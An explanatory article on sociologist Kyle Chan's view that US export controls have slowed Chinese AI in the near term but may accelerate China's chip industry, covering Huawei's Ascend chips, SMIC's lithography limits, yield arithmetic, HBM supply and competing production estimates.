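# Kyle Chan on China's Chip Industry under US Export Controls

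## Kyle Chan, Huawei and the US chip controls

Kyle Chan is an American sociologist who studies Chinese industrial policy. He is a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and writes the newsletter High Capacity. Since 2025 he has written repeatedly about China's chip industry and the US export controls on it. These controls, partly matched by US allies, restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. He argues that they have slowed China's AI development in the near term but may speed up its chip industry in the longer run.

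Chan came to the subject through his doctoral research at Princeton on China's high-speed rail programme. In an interview with Brookings, *Meet new fellow Kyle Chan, China technology expert*, he said that China pushed foreign train makers into joint ventures, Chinese manufacturers learned from them, and China then developed its own models. He began to see the same sequence in solar cells, telecom equipment and semiconductors. In 2025 he was a postdoctoral researcher in sociology at Princeton and an adjunct researcher at RAND, a policy research organisation; he moved to Brookings that October. He studies industrial policy and is not a chip engineer, and he relies on market researchers and the press for production figures.

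Most of his writing on chips is short. In 2025 he wrote the introduction to an English translation of He Pengyu's essay *Why China Is Winning the Chip War Against the U.S*, which argues for older, simpler chips. *Huawei the Hydra*, his review of Eva Dou's history of Huawei, appeared in the magazine Phenomenal World on 1 May 2025. On 26 June 2025 RAND published *Full Stack* by Chan, Smith and colleagues, a study of Chinese state support for AI from chips to applications. His main statement on the controls is his written testimony of 16 April 2026 to the House Select Committee on China, at a hearing titled *China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge*. He also hosts a High Capacity podcast. In *Is China Building the Next Nvidia?* he and the industry analyst Paul Triolo discuss Huawei and Chinese chipmaking tools, and an episode of 28 April 2026 with TP Huang covers the AI company DeepSeek's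 use of Huawei chips.

Ren Zhengfei founded Huawei in 1987 as a small supplier of telephone switches. It now designs China's best-known AI chips, the Ascend series. In its overview *Semiconductors*, MERICS, a Berlin institute for research on China, describes Huawei as the central force in the state's effort to develop homegrown chips, with stakes in 97 companies through its investment arm. Other Chinese chip firms are wary of Huawei's dominance, according to the US policy journal American Affairs.

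### From design to finished chip

An AI chip is a processor built to train and run AI models. Nvidia's GPUs are the standard example. A chip designer, such as Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon, first draws up the circuit using specialised software. Most of this software comes from American firms. The designer then sends the design to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. TSMC of Taiwan is the world's leading foundry, and SMIC is the largest in China.

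The foundry builds the circuit layer by layer on a silicon disc called a wafer. A deposition machine lays down a thin film, a lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating, an etching machine removes material where the pattern leaves it exposed, and measuring machines check the result. An advanced chip goes through dozens of these rounds before a saw cuts the wafer into dies, pieces that each carry one circuit. Few companies build these machines. ASML of the Netherlands dominates lithography, while Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA of the United States and Tokyo Electron of Japan supply much of the rest. Chinese challengers include NAURA and AMEC in etching and deposition, SMEE in lithography, and SiCarrier, which has ties to Huawei.

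An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made in other factories. HBM is a stack of memory dies connected electrically through the silicon, and without it the processor sits idle waiting for data. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the market. In *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) cites an estimate by the analyst Dylan Patel that HBM accounts for roughly half the cost of manufacturing an Nvidia AI chip. In the last step, packaging, a factory mounts the processor and memory side by side on a common base and tests the result. A package can also hold more than one processor die, as in Huawei's Ascend 910C, which consists of two 910B dies.

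Lithography is the step that gives China the most trouble. Engineers name each generation of manufacturing, or process node, in nanometres; a smaller number means denser circuits, though it no longer measures any actual part of the chip. How fine a pattern a machine can print in one exposure depends on its light:

half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

Half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next, λ is the wavelength, NA describes how wide a cone of light the optics collect, and k₁ is a process factor that cannot go below 0.25. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nm and have an NA of 1.35, so the smallest half-pitch they can print in one exposure is about 36 nm. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nm, so their limit is about 10 nm even with a lower NA of 0.33. The tightest wiring on a 7 nm chip has a half-pitch of about 20 nm, which is too small for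 a single DUV exposure but well within the range of EUV.

A foundry without EUV can still print dense layers by multi-patterning. It splits each layer into two or more sparser patterns and prints them in turn, so that the lines of the second fall between the lines of the first. TSMC used the same method for its first 7 nm process, introduced in 2018. But each extra pass takes up machine time, must line up with the previous pass to within a few nanometres, and adds deposition and etching steps, each of which can introduce defects. At 5 nm the foundry needs even more passes. American Affairs reports that SMIC has been pushing its ASML machines beyond their intended use to make Huawei's chips, often with low and inconsistent yields.

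Yield is the share of manufactured dies that work, and it falls hardest on AI chips because their dies are big. If defects land on the wafer at random, with an average of D per square centimetre, the chance that a die of area A has none is

Y = e^(−A × D)

At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, about 90% of phone processors measuring 1 square centimetre would have no defects, compared with 55% of AI dies measuring 6 square centimetres. At 0.5 defects per square centimetre, the phone chip's yield would fall to 61%, which a company can tolerate, but the AI die's would fall to 5%. Real yields are better than this simple model suggests, since designers include spare circuits and sell dies with a few faulty sections switched off. But defects still reduce the yield of large dies more, so a Chinese foundry's success with a phone chip is weak evidence that it can make AI chips in quantity.

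### The controls, 2019 to 2026

In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that American firms may supply only under licence. MERICS counted 33 US-based companies among Huawei's 92 core suppliers. TSMC could still make Huawei's chips after the listing because it is not an American company.

The first Trump administration also pressured the Dutch government into withholding the licence ASML needed to ship an EUV machine to China. ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines for commercial use. Chinese foundries kept their DUV machines and could buy more.

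Then, in May 2020, Washington cut Huawei off from TSMC by applying the foreign direct product rule, which extends US jurisdiction to goods that foreigners make with American technology. TSMC's factories depend on American equipment, so it had to stop manufacturing Huawei's designs. This hurt Huawei more than the Entity List had, because it lost the best foundry in the world and had to turn to SMIC, which the EUV block had limited to older lithography.

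On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration extended its restrictions from one company to China as a whole. Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022), a law firm's summary, lists new controls on advanced computing chips, on items for chip manufacturing and supercomputers, and on foreign products made with US technology. Chinese buyers lost access to Nvidia's A100 and H100. Chinese factories lost American equipment and support from American staff for making processors at 16/14 nm or finer and more advanced memory. Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research pulled their US personnel out of SMIC and the two leading Chinese memory makers, YMTC and CXMT, according to American Affairs. Japan and the Netherlands had not yet agreed to matching rules, so their toolmakers could fill the gap left by the American suppliers.

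Less than a year later, in August 2023, Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7 nm processor that HiSilicon designed and SMIC made. CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* treated the phone as Huawei's return to a 5G business that the controls had effectively shut it out of.

The Commerce Department tightened its chip controls in October 2023 to prevent evasion. Nvidia had been selling China chips designed to fall just under the 2022 limits, so the department changed the performance measures to cover them. It also began to require notification for certain chips just below the new limits. According to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, companies headquartered in China now needed a licence wherever in the world they took delivery, so they could no longer avoid the controls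 by using a foreign subsidiary.

Until December 2024, Chinese firms could still buy high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in huge volumes, and Huawei got most of its supply from Samsung. The controls of 2 December banned sales of any HBM that moves more than 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of its area. In practice, this leaves only HBM2 available, a type introduced in 2016, and even HBM2 may not go into AI chips. The controls also covered machines for making HBM and added 140 organisations to the Entity List. They restricted other tools with the stated aim of making multi-patterning harder, but left some of the older immersion DUV machines, which print through a film of water, outside the country-wide ban.

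Industry sources told CSIS that SMIC, Huawei and YMTC had set up shell companies and partner firms to deceive exporters and keep buying American equipment despite the controls. Much of that equipment also works for older nodes, so a buyer can plausibly claim an innocent use.

In January 2026 the Commerce Department loosened one control. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for certain chips, including Nvidia's H200, with case-by-case review. In November the department tightened another control. Chinese companies had been renting computing power in data centres abroad that were full of American chips, and the rules on physical shipments did not cover this. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, gives the example of Megaspeed, a Singapore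 company that serves Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia and that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a new rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, requires exporters to have a licence to send advanced AI chips to any data centre that they know will provide a significant volume of computing to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. That is about 760 of Nvidia's H100s, a small cluster by current standards. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026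 and gives data centres that already serve such customers 90 days to obtain a licence. It exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. It also requires a licence for chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for companies headquartered in the US.

This control affects China's chip industry through demand, rather than by restricting supplies to its factories as the earlier controls on equipment and memory did. Chan had listed overseas computing among the likely reasons Chinese AI labs stay close behind American ones. A lab that can no longer rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia has one more reason to buy from Huawei at home.

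### Slowed, redirected or accelerated

This sequence of events is largely undisputed, but views on how it affected China's chip effort fall into three groups.

Some analysts hold that the controls slowed China's chip industry. After a TSMC-made die was found in Huawei's Ascend 910B, in breach of the rules, MERICS took this as a sign that the controls were having their intended effect, in *Export control breach reveals China's continuing struggle to produce high-end semiconductors*. The inference is reasonable, because Huawei would have had little reason to obtain dies illicitly if SMIC had supplied enough good ones, but the breach also shows that the controls leak. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* adds that the computing power used in leading AI training runs has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018, so China needs both better chips and many more of them to keep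 up. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, accepts that the controls caused a delay but denies that this delay can secure a lasting American lead.

A second view is that the controls mainly changed the direction of China's chip effort. China already had a national plan for semiconductors in 2014, well before any of these rules. In his introduction to He Pengyu's essay, Chan lists some of the workarounds: the open-source chip architecture RISC-V, older DUV lithography, stacked packaging, and chiplets, which are small dies that together do the work of a large one. He Pengyu argues that Washington's focus on advanced chips left China room to expand in mature ones, and that the skills and revenue from these will carry over to advanced chips.

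The third answer is that the controls accelerated China's effort. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues in *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) that Chinese customers who would prefer American chips have to buy domestic ones, and that their orders fund the innovation needed to replace the American chips.

Chan draws on both the first and third answers, which are compatible because they concern different things at different times. A foundry without EUV may produce fewer working AI dies this year than it otherwise would, and for the same reason may buy from Chinese toolmakers what it would once have bought from ASML or Applied Materials.

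## Chan's case: slower AI now, perhaps a faster chip industry later

In his House testimony, Chan (2026) argues that the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but "may ultimately accelerate" chip development over the medium and long term. He is surer of the slowdown, which has already happened, than of the acceleration, which is a forecast. Elsewhere he writes that the controls "have helped to slow" Chinese AI, which leaves room for other causes.

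Chan also says, without hedging, that the controls have stimulated China's efforts to develop its chip industry. Effort here means money, political attention and engineers' time, all of which can rise a long way before output does. He does not go so far as to say that the controls have already backfired.

### Scarce computing power

Training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of processors running for weeks or months. A lab with fewer processors has to train a smaller model, wait longer or run fewer experiments. Chan writes that Chinese labs, especially startups, cannot match the scale of their American competitors, and that China's best models trail the best American models by several months or more.

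But he also attributes the lag to Chinese companies having much less to spend. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. With a gap that size, most Chinese labs would be short of computing power even if Nvidia could sell them whatever they ordered. The controls may have caused some of the spending gap, since a company that cannot buy the best chips has less reason to budget for them. Chan does not estimate how much of the lag the controls caused.

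Chan has to explain why the lag is so short. The likely reasons he lists include more efficient models, chip smuggling, computing power rented abroad and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all documented distillation campaigns against their models. Chan takes these seriously but thinks distillation can improve a model only up to a point, and he credits Chinese labs with real innovations that American researchers recognise. Smuggling and renting abroad weaken the controls but don't cancel them, because a lab that gets computing power this way faces extra expense, delays and legal risk.

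### Why both claims can hold

When Washington bars Nvidia from selling its best chips in China, the shortage hurts Chinese AI labs but can bring orders to Huawei and SMIC, which face less competition. According to *Full Stack*, by Chan and colleagues, Chinese companies must then choose between using their limited computing power to build better models now and using it to build resilience to later sanctions. A lab whose engineers spend months rewriting software for Huawei's Ascend chips will release its next model later, but the next round of controls will hurt it less.

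The controls on equipment are harder to reconcile with Chan's forecast, because they are holding back the same industry that he thinks they may speed up. He names advanced manufacturing capacity as China's main near-term bottleneck and blames the restrictions on chipmaking equipment for it. For his forecast to come true, Chinese toolmakers must first replace the machines that foundries would otherwise have bought, and then improve on them faster than China's industry would have advanced with foreign equipment. Chan does not try to prove that they will. He mentions a prototype EUV machine in a Shenzhen laboratory, which Reuters reported, but thinks commercial use is probably years away.

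When Chan says the controls may accelerate China's chip industry, he is comparing it with what it would have been without them. He does not expect Chinese AI chips to match the best American ones, chip for chip, in the foreseeable future, and his claim could be true even if China never catches up with Nvidia.

### Two shocks and a national programme

Chan thinks China's chip effort began well before the US controls. He traces it from the founding of two foundries, Hua Hong in the 1990s and SMIC in 2000, to the 2014 plan, which aimed at world leadership in every major segment of the industry by 2030. He says the Trump administration's TSMC and EUV blocks, and then the Biden administration's controls of October 2022 and 2023, "kicked China's semiconductor efforts into high gear".

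Chan writes that these measures shocked China's Communist Party and government. Policymakers then made self-sufficiency a priority across the entire supply chain, not just in chip manufacturing. Huawei's experience helps explain why they went so far. It could design its own chips but still lost access to them because its foundry depended on American machines. A Chinese foundry that buys foreign machines has the same weakness, as does a Chinese toolmaker that buys foreign lenses or lasers. Each replacement moves the dependence one step further up the chain, so a government that wants to be safe from the next round of controls ends up trying to replace everything.

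Chan compares the resulting programme to the Manhattan Project, the American wartime effort to build the atomic bomb, and points out that China's latest Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" with a particular focus on semiconductors. Chan (2025) had already written in his newsletter, in *China's AI industrial policy*, that China was developing alternatives at every layer of AI technology, largely because it needed to withstand escalating US sanctions. MERICS agrees that the effort became more urgent as the US cut off access to advanced chips. Chan's evidence and the institute's both support that claim, but not the stronger one that the effort has produced better results.

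Huawei has taken the lead in coordinating this programme. According to Chan's 2025 review in Phenomenal World, the government gave the company the job of making the whole chip supply chain self-sufficient. Huawei sends teams of engineers and managers to other Chinese chip companies to solve production problems. It is also working on replacements for ASML's EUV machines at two huge research sites, in Shanghai and Shenzhen.

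A new machine improves only when a factory runs it and reports its faults, but a foundry that tries out an unproven machine risks ruining wafers it could have sold. Huawei needs both the machine and the chips, so it has a reason to coordinate the two sides and absorb some of the cost. It also has unusually broad experience. In AI Proem's *What the U.S. Misreads About China's Tech Rise with Kyle Chan*, an interview soon after he joined Brookings, Chan called Huawei probably the ultimate "Swiss Army Knife" company, one that had moved from telecoms equipment into phones, AI chips and driving systems. Huawei's outlook suits the task too. On the ChinaTalk podcast *The House of Huawei*, Chan said its founder, Ren Zhengfei, and China's political leaders share a belief that the world is dangerous and that they must rely on themselves.

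### The precedent of telecoms

Chan's review, *Huawei the Hydra*, mostly describes how China had done something similar before. In the 1980s the country imported all its telephone switches. In 1984 it set up Shanghai Bell, a joint venture with a Belgian company, and a group of Chinese research institutes, one of them military, studied the technology and designed the first Chinese digital switches. The state created Great Dragon to sell them and made it the national champion. Software problems in the switches then nearly drove Great Dragon out of the market.

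China's telecoms industry survived this because Huawei, ZTE and Datang were also competing for orders. In Phenomenal World, Chan calls the approach "managed competition", in which the state supports a few strong companies and lets them compete for the market under supervision. He writes that a monopoly for Great Dragon would have been a disaster for the whole country.

The precedent applies only partly to chips. Shanghai Bell brought in foreign technology and trained a generation of Chinese engineers on it. Huawei later worked with Nortel, Nokia and Motorola and ran more than twenty research centres in the US and Europe. The controls block much of this kind of learning from abroad. Chan told AI Proem that suspicion of the international partnerships from which China had long benefited was one thing that could upset his expectations for Chinese technology. The chip programme also depends more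 on a single company than the telecoms effort did, which brings back some of the risk that Great Dragon once posed.

Huawei had prepared to lose access to foreign chips. Chan writes in Phenomenal World that it had stockpiled enough chips for two years and that its design unit, HiSilicon, had spent years developing substitutes, or "spare tires". After the US put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, this backup plan became the company's top priority. The sanctions still did severe damage. Huawei sold its Honor phone business for $15 billion in 2020, and its revenue fell by 27% the following year.

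The recovery came with the Mate 60 Pro in August 2023, and in December 2024 Huawei released a version of its HarmonyOS phone system built fully in-house. Ren told President Xi that worries about China's lack of its own chips and operating systems had eased. Brookings' *Ball game's over*, a commentary by other writers, treats the phone as proof that Huawei could again sell products fully competitive with American ones. That may be right about phones, but the Mate 60 Pro is weaker evidence about AI chips, whose dies are much larger. Huawei was also working on substitutes, its "spare tires," before Washington cut it off, so the sanctions changed the scale and urgency of the work but did not begin it.

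Near the end of the review, Chan asks whether forcing China to rely on itself has sped up its technological development, and whether the US is now falling behind as a result. He says Eva Dou's book does not address these questions, and he does not answer them either.

### From a question to a tentative answer

Eight weeks later, in *Full Stack*, Chan and colleagues put more weight on how the controls were hurting China. Restrictions on AI chips and the equipment to make them were limiting Chinese developers' computing power, and massive state support could not easily remove that bottleneck. The state was also allocating AI chips to companies inefficiently. Even so, they expected China to remain "at least a close second" to the US in AI.

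By April 2026 Chan was saying that the controls may eventually speed up China's chip development, a question he had earlier left open. His view of AI hardly changed. In both years he thought that scarce computing power was holding Chinese labs back without stopping them. He has sometimes sounded bolder about China in general. The New York Times ran a 2025 opinion piece of his under the headline "In the Future, China Will Be Dominant, the U.S. Will Be Irrelevant". Yet he told AI Proem that America's huge investment in computing could give it an edge in the long run, and he testified that the US has a clear lead in computing scale and model performance.

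Chan (2026) opened a May 2026 podcast episode, *China's semiconductor industrial policy*, by again describing China's huge push across the entire supply chain, from lithography to high-bandwidth memory. In June, he and David Edelman of MIT discussed why the US and China had chosen such different AI strategies on Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?* (2026).

### Ways around the controls

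Besides slowing some work and spurring other work, a restriction can send engineers in a different direction. Chan wrote about this in early 2025, in his introduction to He's essay on mature chips. Chan drew a comparison with China's carmakers, which had struggled with combustion engines and got ahead through batteries and electric vehicles. He thinks people fixate on single measures of progress, such as process nodes, and that countries playing catch-up may do better by finding a new one. He calls this "overtaking on the curve", a Chinese expression from racing.

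A large, varied industry can help even if its products are old-fashioned, because it gives companies somewhere to practise. The piece by He uses Japan as its historical example. Japanese calculator makers needed cheap chips that used little power, so the country's manufacturers developed CMOS, a type of circuit that most American firms had neglected. They applied this experience to memory chips, and by the end of the 1980s Japan held over half the world semiconductor market. In his introduction to the piece, Chan cites a forecast that China will have 39% of the world's capacity for mature chips by 2027, and expects chip design, manufacturing and the industries that use chips to improve together.

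This route is limited for AI chips because mature production does not show a foundry how to print 7 nm circuits with good yields. Companies can still use it to earn revenue and to learn packaging, design and how to run a factory at high volume. Better packaging can join several dies into a stronger processor, but a foundry still has to make those dies.

In his testimony a year later, Chan described a similar shift in software, with Chinese labs turning to algorithms and engineering to make up for missing chips. Many of their models use a mixture of experts, a design that activates only some of a model's parameters (its learned numbers) for each token (a word or piece of a word). Processing each token takes roughly two operations per active parameter, so a model that activates 40 billion of its 1 trillion parameters needs about 80 billion operations per token, compared with 2 trillion if it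 used them all.

This reduces processing but not storage, since the chips still have to hold the whole model. Labs reduce storage by quantisation, which means keeping each parameter in a less precise format. Going from 16 bits per parameter to 4 shrinks a model with 1 trillion parameters from 2 terabytes to half a terabyte. Alibaba has pushed 4-bit versions of its Qwen models, and Moonshot AI built its Kimi-K2-Thinking model for 4-bit precision from the start. The method is especially useful in China because Chan expects Chinese chips to stay well behind Nvidia's in memory capacity and bandwidth, among other things.

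Long texts also require a lot of computation because, in a standard model, each token attends to every token before it. The work grows with the square of the length, so a text of 100,000 tokens requires about 5 billion comparisons. DeepSeek's sparse attention selects only the earlier tokens that seem most relevant. If it selects 2,000 per token, the same text requires about 200 million comparisons, plus a less compute-intensive step to select the tokens. Z.ai has adopted the same approach, and Moonshot developed a different one that handles up to a million tokens.

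Chan thinks Chinese labs make efficiency more central to their research than American labs do, largely out of necessity. He notes that some researchers have found that extremely low precision makes models worse, and that American companies are working on low-precision formats too. Efficiency helps Chinese labs keep up, but they often publish their methods, so an American lab can copy a good one and regain its lead by running it on many more chips.

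The export controls only partly explain China's shift toward efficient models, wide adoption and robots. Chan links the shift to scarce computing power and capital, but also to Beijing's existing goals. He argues that Chinese policymakers care less about reaching artificial general intelligence than about using AI throughout the economy.

### What Chan recommends

Chan still does not call for an end to the controls. He considers them a critical tool for keeping American technology away from China's military and keeping American frontier models ahead. But he wants the US to use them selectively and strategically, and to put most of its effort into its own AI. He told the committee that the controls "are not a panacea, but they have bought us some time", according to the Coalition for a Prosperous America, an advocacy group for domestic producers.

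He thinks the United States should use that time to address three weaknesses, starting with electricity. China added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, while American data centres face a growing power shortage, so he recommends faster permits and grid connections and a better supply of transformers. He would also consider incentives for American labs to release open models, and he wants a national programme to give university researchers large-scale computing power. Separately, he suggests that the two governments consider common AI safety protocols, though he expects low trust to make this difficult.

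Another witness at the hearing, Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, urged Congress to "hold the line on export controls and close the loopholes", according to Bloomberg Law's *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China* (2026). He and Chan agree that controls should stay, but differ over how much more the US can gain from them. Chan names no existing rule that he would drop, so it is hard to tell what a more selective policy would look like.

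The case for slowing Chinese AI now depends largely on how much the US gains from the extra time. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, treats recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors, as central to the current debate over US technology controls. If recursive self-improvement can widen a lead of several months, slowing Chinese AI now could be worthwhile even if China's chip industry ends up stronger. Chan expects a longer contest, won by the country that best turns AI into broad economic and social gains. That would give China's chipmakers time to narrow the gap.

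## How many AI chips China can make

Chan expects growing chip output and more usable designs, such as Huawei's Ascend 950 series, to keep China's AI industry progressing despite the controls. In his April 2026 testimony, he cites an estimate by the market researcher IDC that Chinese chips made up 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, with about half of those sales going to Huawei. Nvidia had 90% or more of the market before 2023. For 2026, Chan reports plans for 750,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950PR chips and 500,000 AI chips from Cambricon, a smaller Chinese rival.

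### What the market share leaves out

A company's market share can rise just because its competitor is forced to sell less. Suppose Chinese firms sell 10 chips in China and Nvidia sells 90. If Washington cuts Nvidia's sales to 15, the Chinese share jumps from 10% to 40%, even though China hasn't made any more chips. Chinese output has grown, but the 41% share reflects both that growth and the restrictions on Nvidia's sales. It also leaves out the chips that Chinese labs rent abroad, and probably most of the smuggled ones.

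Analysts compare chips' computing power by converting them into H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* and the research institute Epoch AI both divide a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100. An Ascend 950 counts as about half an H100, so 750,000 of them equal about 375,000 H100s. Cambricon's 500,000 chips would add perhaps 125,000 if they match its Siyuan 590. The total would be about 500,000, or about 2% of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that about 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there, compared with 72% in the US.

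### Clusters of weaker chips

Huawei makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs, while Nvidia's standard system links 72 chips. The best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's in late 2025, so the two systems have roughly equal processing power on paper.

Nvidia fits its 72 chips into one rack and connects them with copper. Huawei needs 16 racks and, according to Forrester's *Huawei Just Raised The Stakes*, 6,912 optical modules, which convert electrical signals to light. The extra chips and modules use more electricity and floor space and add more parts that can fail. China's abundant electricity makes the higher power use easier to accept, but a cluster with five times as many chips also uses more scarce dies and memory.

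The Atlas 950 SuperPoD is much larger, with up to 8,192 Ascend 950s. On paper that equals about 1,200 of Nvidia's B300s, or 17 Nvidia racks. The full system has eight pods of 16 racks, with 64 chips in each rack. At this size Huawei cannot give every chip a full-speed path to every other, so traffic between distant chips has to share links. Epoch AI thinks the design could suit mixture-of-experts models if the software keeps most traffic local, but Huawei has not published the figures needed to judge this.

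Huawei calls these clusters supernodes. In September 2026 it announced that customers had deployed more than 1,000 of the 910C version, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If each has the full 384 chips, together they contain about 400,000. TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) reports that Huawei set 30 September as the date to start renting out Ascend 950 clusters in China and 30 November for the rest of the world. Huawei also conceded that it could not make enough chips to meet demand, according to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026).

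### Wafers per month or per year

Advanced manufacturing is the bottleneck Chan stresses most. In his testimony, Chan cites Nikkei for an output of 20,000 wafers "per year", rising to 100,000 in one to two years. But Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* gives no unit of time for either number. Asia Business Daily's *Nikkei Asia* and Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* both give the target as 100,000 wafers a month, and the industry usually states capacity by the month. Chan seems to have added "per year", which would understate output twelvefold if the figures are monthly.

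His own production figures support the monthly reading. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from March 2025, estimated that a wafer holds about 80 Ascend 910B dies of 665 square millimetres. A source told CSIS that about 16 work fully, a yield of 20%. The Financial Times had reported 40%, but CSIS's sources rejected that figure. CSIS suggests it may include dies that work with reduced performance.

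In the simple yield model, a 20% yield at that size implies 0.24 defects per square centimetre. The Ascend 950's dies are about 400 square millimetres, so at the same defect rate 38% of them would work, or about 50 per wafer. Each 950 needs two dies, so Huawei would need about 30,000 wafers to make 750,000 of the 950PR. That is more than 20,000 a year, not counting the wafers SMIC needs for phone processors.

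Even when read as monthly figures, the estimates differ. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Nikkei's sources gave less than 20,000 for the whole country in early 2026. One likely reason is that SemiAnalysis estimated capacity while Nikkei reported output, and a factory may have machines it cannot yet use fully. According to CSIS, SMIC had enough lithography machines in late 2024 for 85,000 wafers a month across two plants, but lacked tools for etching, deposition and inspection. It then obtained some from other Chinese factories and aimed for 50,000 wafers a month at 7 nm by the end of 2025.

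Even at 20,000 wafers a month, SMIC could make about 1.4 million Ascend 910C chips a year if it used all of that capacity for them, with a 20% yield and a quarter of the chips lost in packaging. It can't, because it needs the same production lines for phone chips and other customers. Nikkei's sources said that central and local governments help decide which chip designers get capacity, and that Huawei gets the most.

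### McGuire's comparison with Nvidia

Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, argued in December 2025 that Huawei was falling further behind Nvidia. The Trump administration had just said it would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, partly because it thought Huawei was becoming a serious competitor. McGuire compared the two companies' total computing power by multiplying the number of chips each would make by their advertised performance. He included a median case for Huawei and a high case with twice the output.

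| Year | Huawei chips, median case | Huawei chips, high case | Nvidia chips | Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's, high case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 400,000 | 800,000 | 4.5 million | 5% |
| 2026 | 1 million | 2 million | 6.75 million | 4% |
| 2027 | 2 million | 4 million | 10.125 million | 2% |

In the median case, Huawei's share falls to 1% by 2027. McGuire assumes that each year Nvidia makes 50% more chips and introduces a new model, which makes up 20% of Nvidia's production in its first year and 80% in its second. He calculates that even if Huawei's output grew a hundredfold by 2027, it would be less than half of Nvidia's.

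His shares imply a growth rate for Nvidia. In the high case, Huawei makes five times as many chips in 2027 as in 2025, but each Ascend 950 has only about 63% of the 910C's processing power. Since Huawei's share falls from 5% to 2%, Nvidia's total must grow by

(5% / 2%) × 5 × 0.63 ≈ 8

Nvidia would make 2.25 times as many chips over those two years, so its average chip would have to become about 3.5 times as powerful. The shares are rounded, so the implied growth in Nvidia's total computing power could be from about sixfold to twelvefold.

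McGuire's forecast for Nvidia depends on the company keeping to its schedule. Epoch AI notes reports that the densest racks of Rubin Ultra, a model planned for 2027, have been delayed to 2028, and it expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips in 2026, fewer than McGuire assumed. If Nvidia's computing power grew only fourfold by 2027, Huawei's in the high case would be about 4% of Nvidia's instead of 2%. But even if Nvidia's output stayed at its 2025 level, Huawei would produce only about 16% as much, so McGuire's main conclusion does not depend on his forecast for Nvidia.

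McGuire leaves out other chip companies, but thinks including them would widen the American lead. He estimates that Google's chips would add 34% to Nvidia's computing power in 2025, while 300,000 Cambricon chips would add 12% to Huawei's. He also leaves out real-world performance. DeepSeek found that Huawei's 910C performed only 60% as well as Nvidia's H100, although it has about 80% of the H100's processing power on paper.

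McGuire's reading of the Ascend 950 is less convincing. The chip has less processing power than its predecessor, the 910C, which he suggests may mean that SMIC is struggling to make powerful chips. Epoch AI also thinks Huawei shrank the dies to get better yields, but smaller dies can increase total output. At the yields worked out above, a wafer provides enough dies for eight 910Cs, equal in computing power to about 6 H100s, or for 25 Ascend 950s, equal to about 12. Huawei may have accepted a weaker chip to get about twice as much computing power from each wafer. The gain would be smaller if the newer SMIC process used for the 950 has more defects.

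### The memory bottleneck

McGuire described his high case for 2025 as twice the highest public estimate. But Patel and colleagues had already forecast 805,000 Ascend chips for that year, and Epoch AI later estimated 800,000. Huawei's 2025 output was therefore probably close to the level McGuire had considered very aggressive.

Patel and colleagues expected the supply of HBM, rather than SMIC, to limit production from then on. A 910C needs eight stacks of HBM. They expected CXMT, China's main memory maker, to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips. They estimated that with unlimited HBM, Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs that year, equivalent to about 4 million H100s, or 17% of Epoch AI's estimate for Nvidia. In trade talks, China asked the US to relax the HBM controls but did not ask for lithography tools or more access to TSMC, which supports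 their view.

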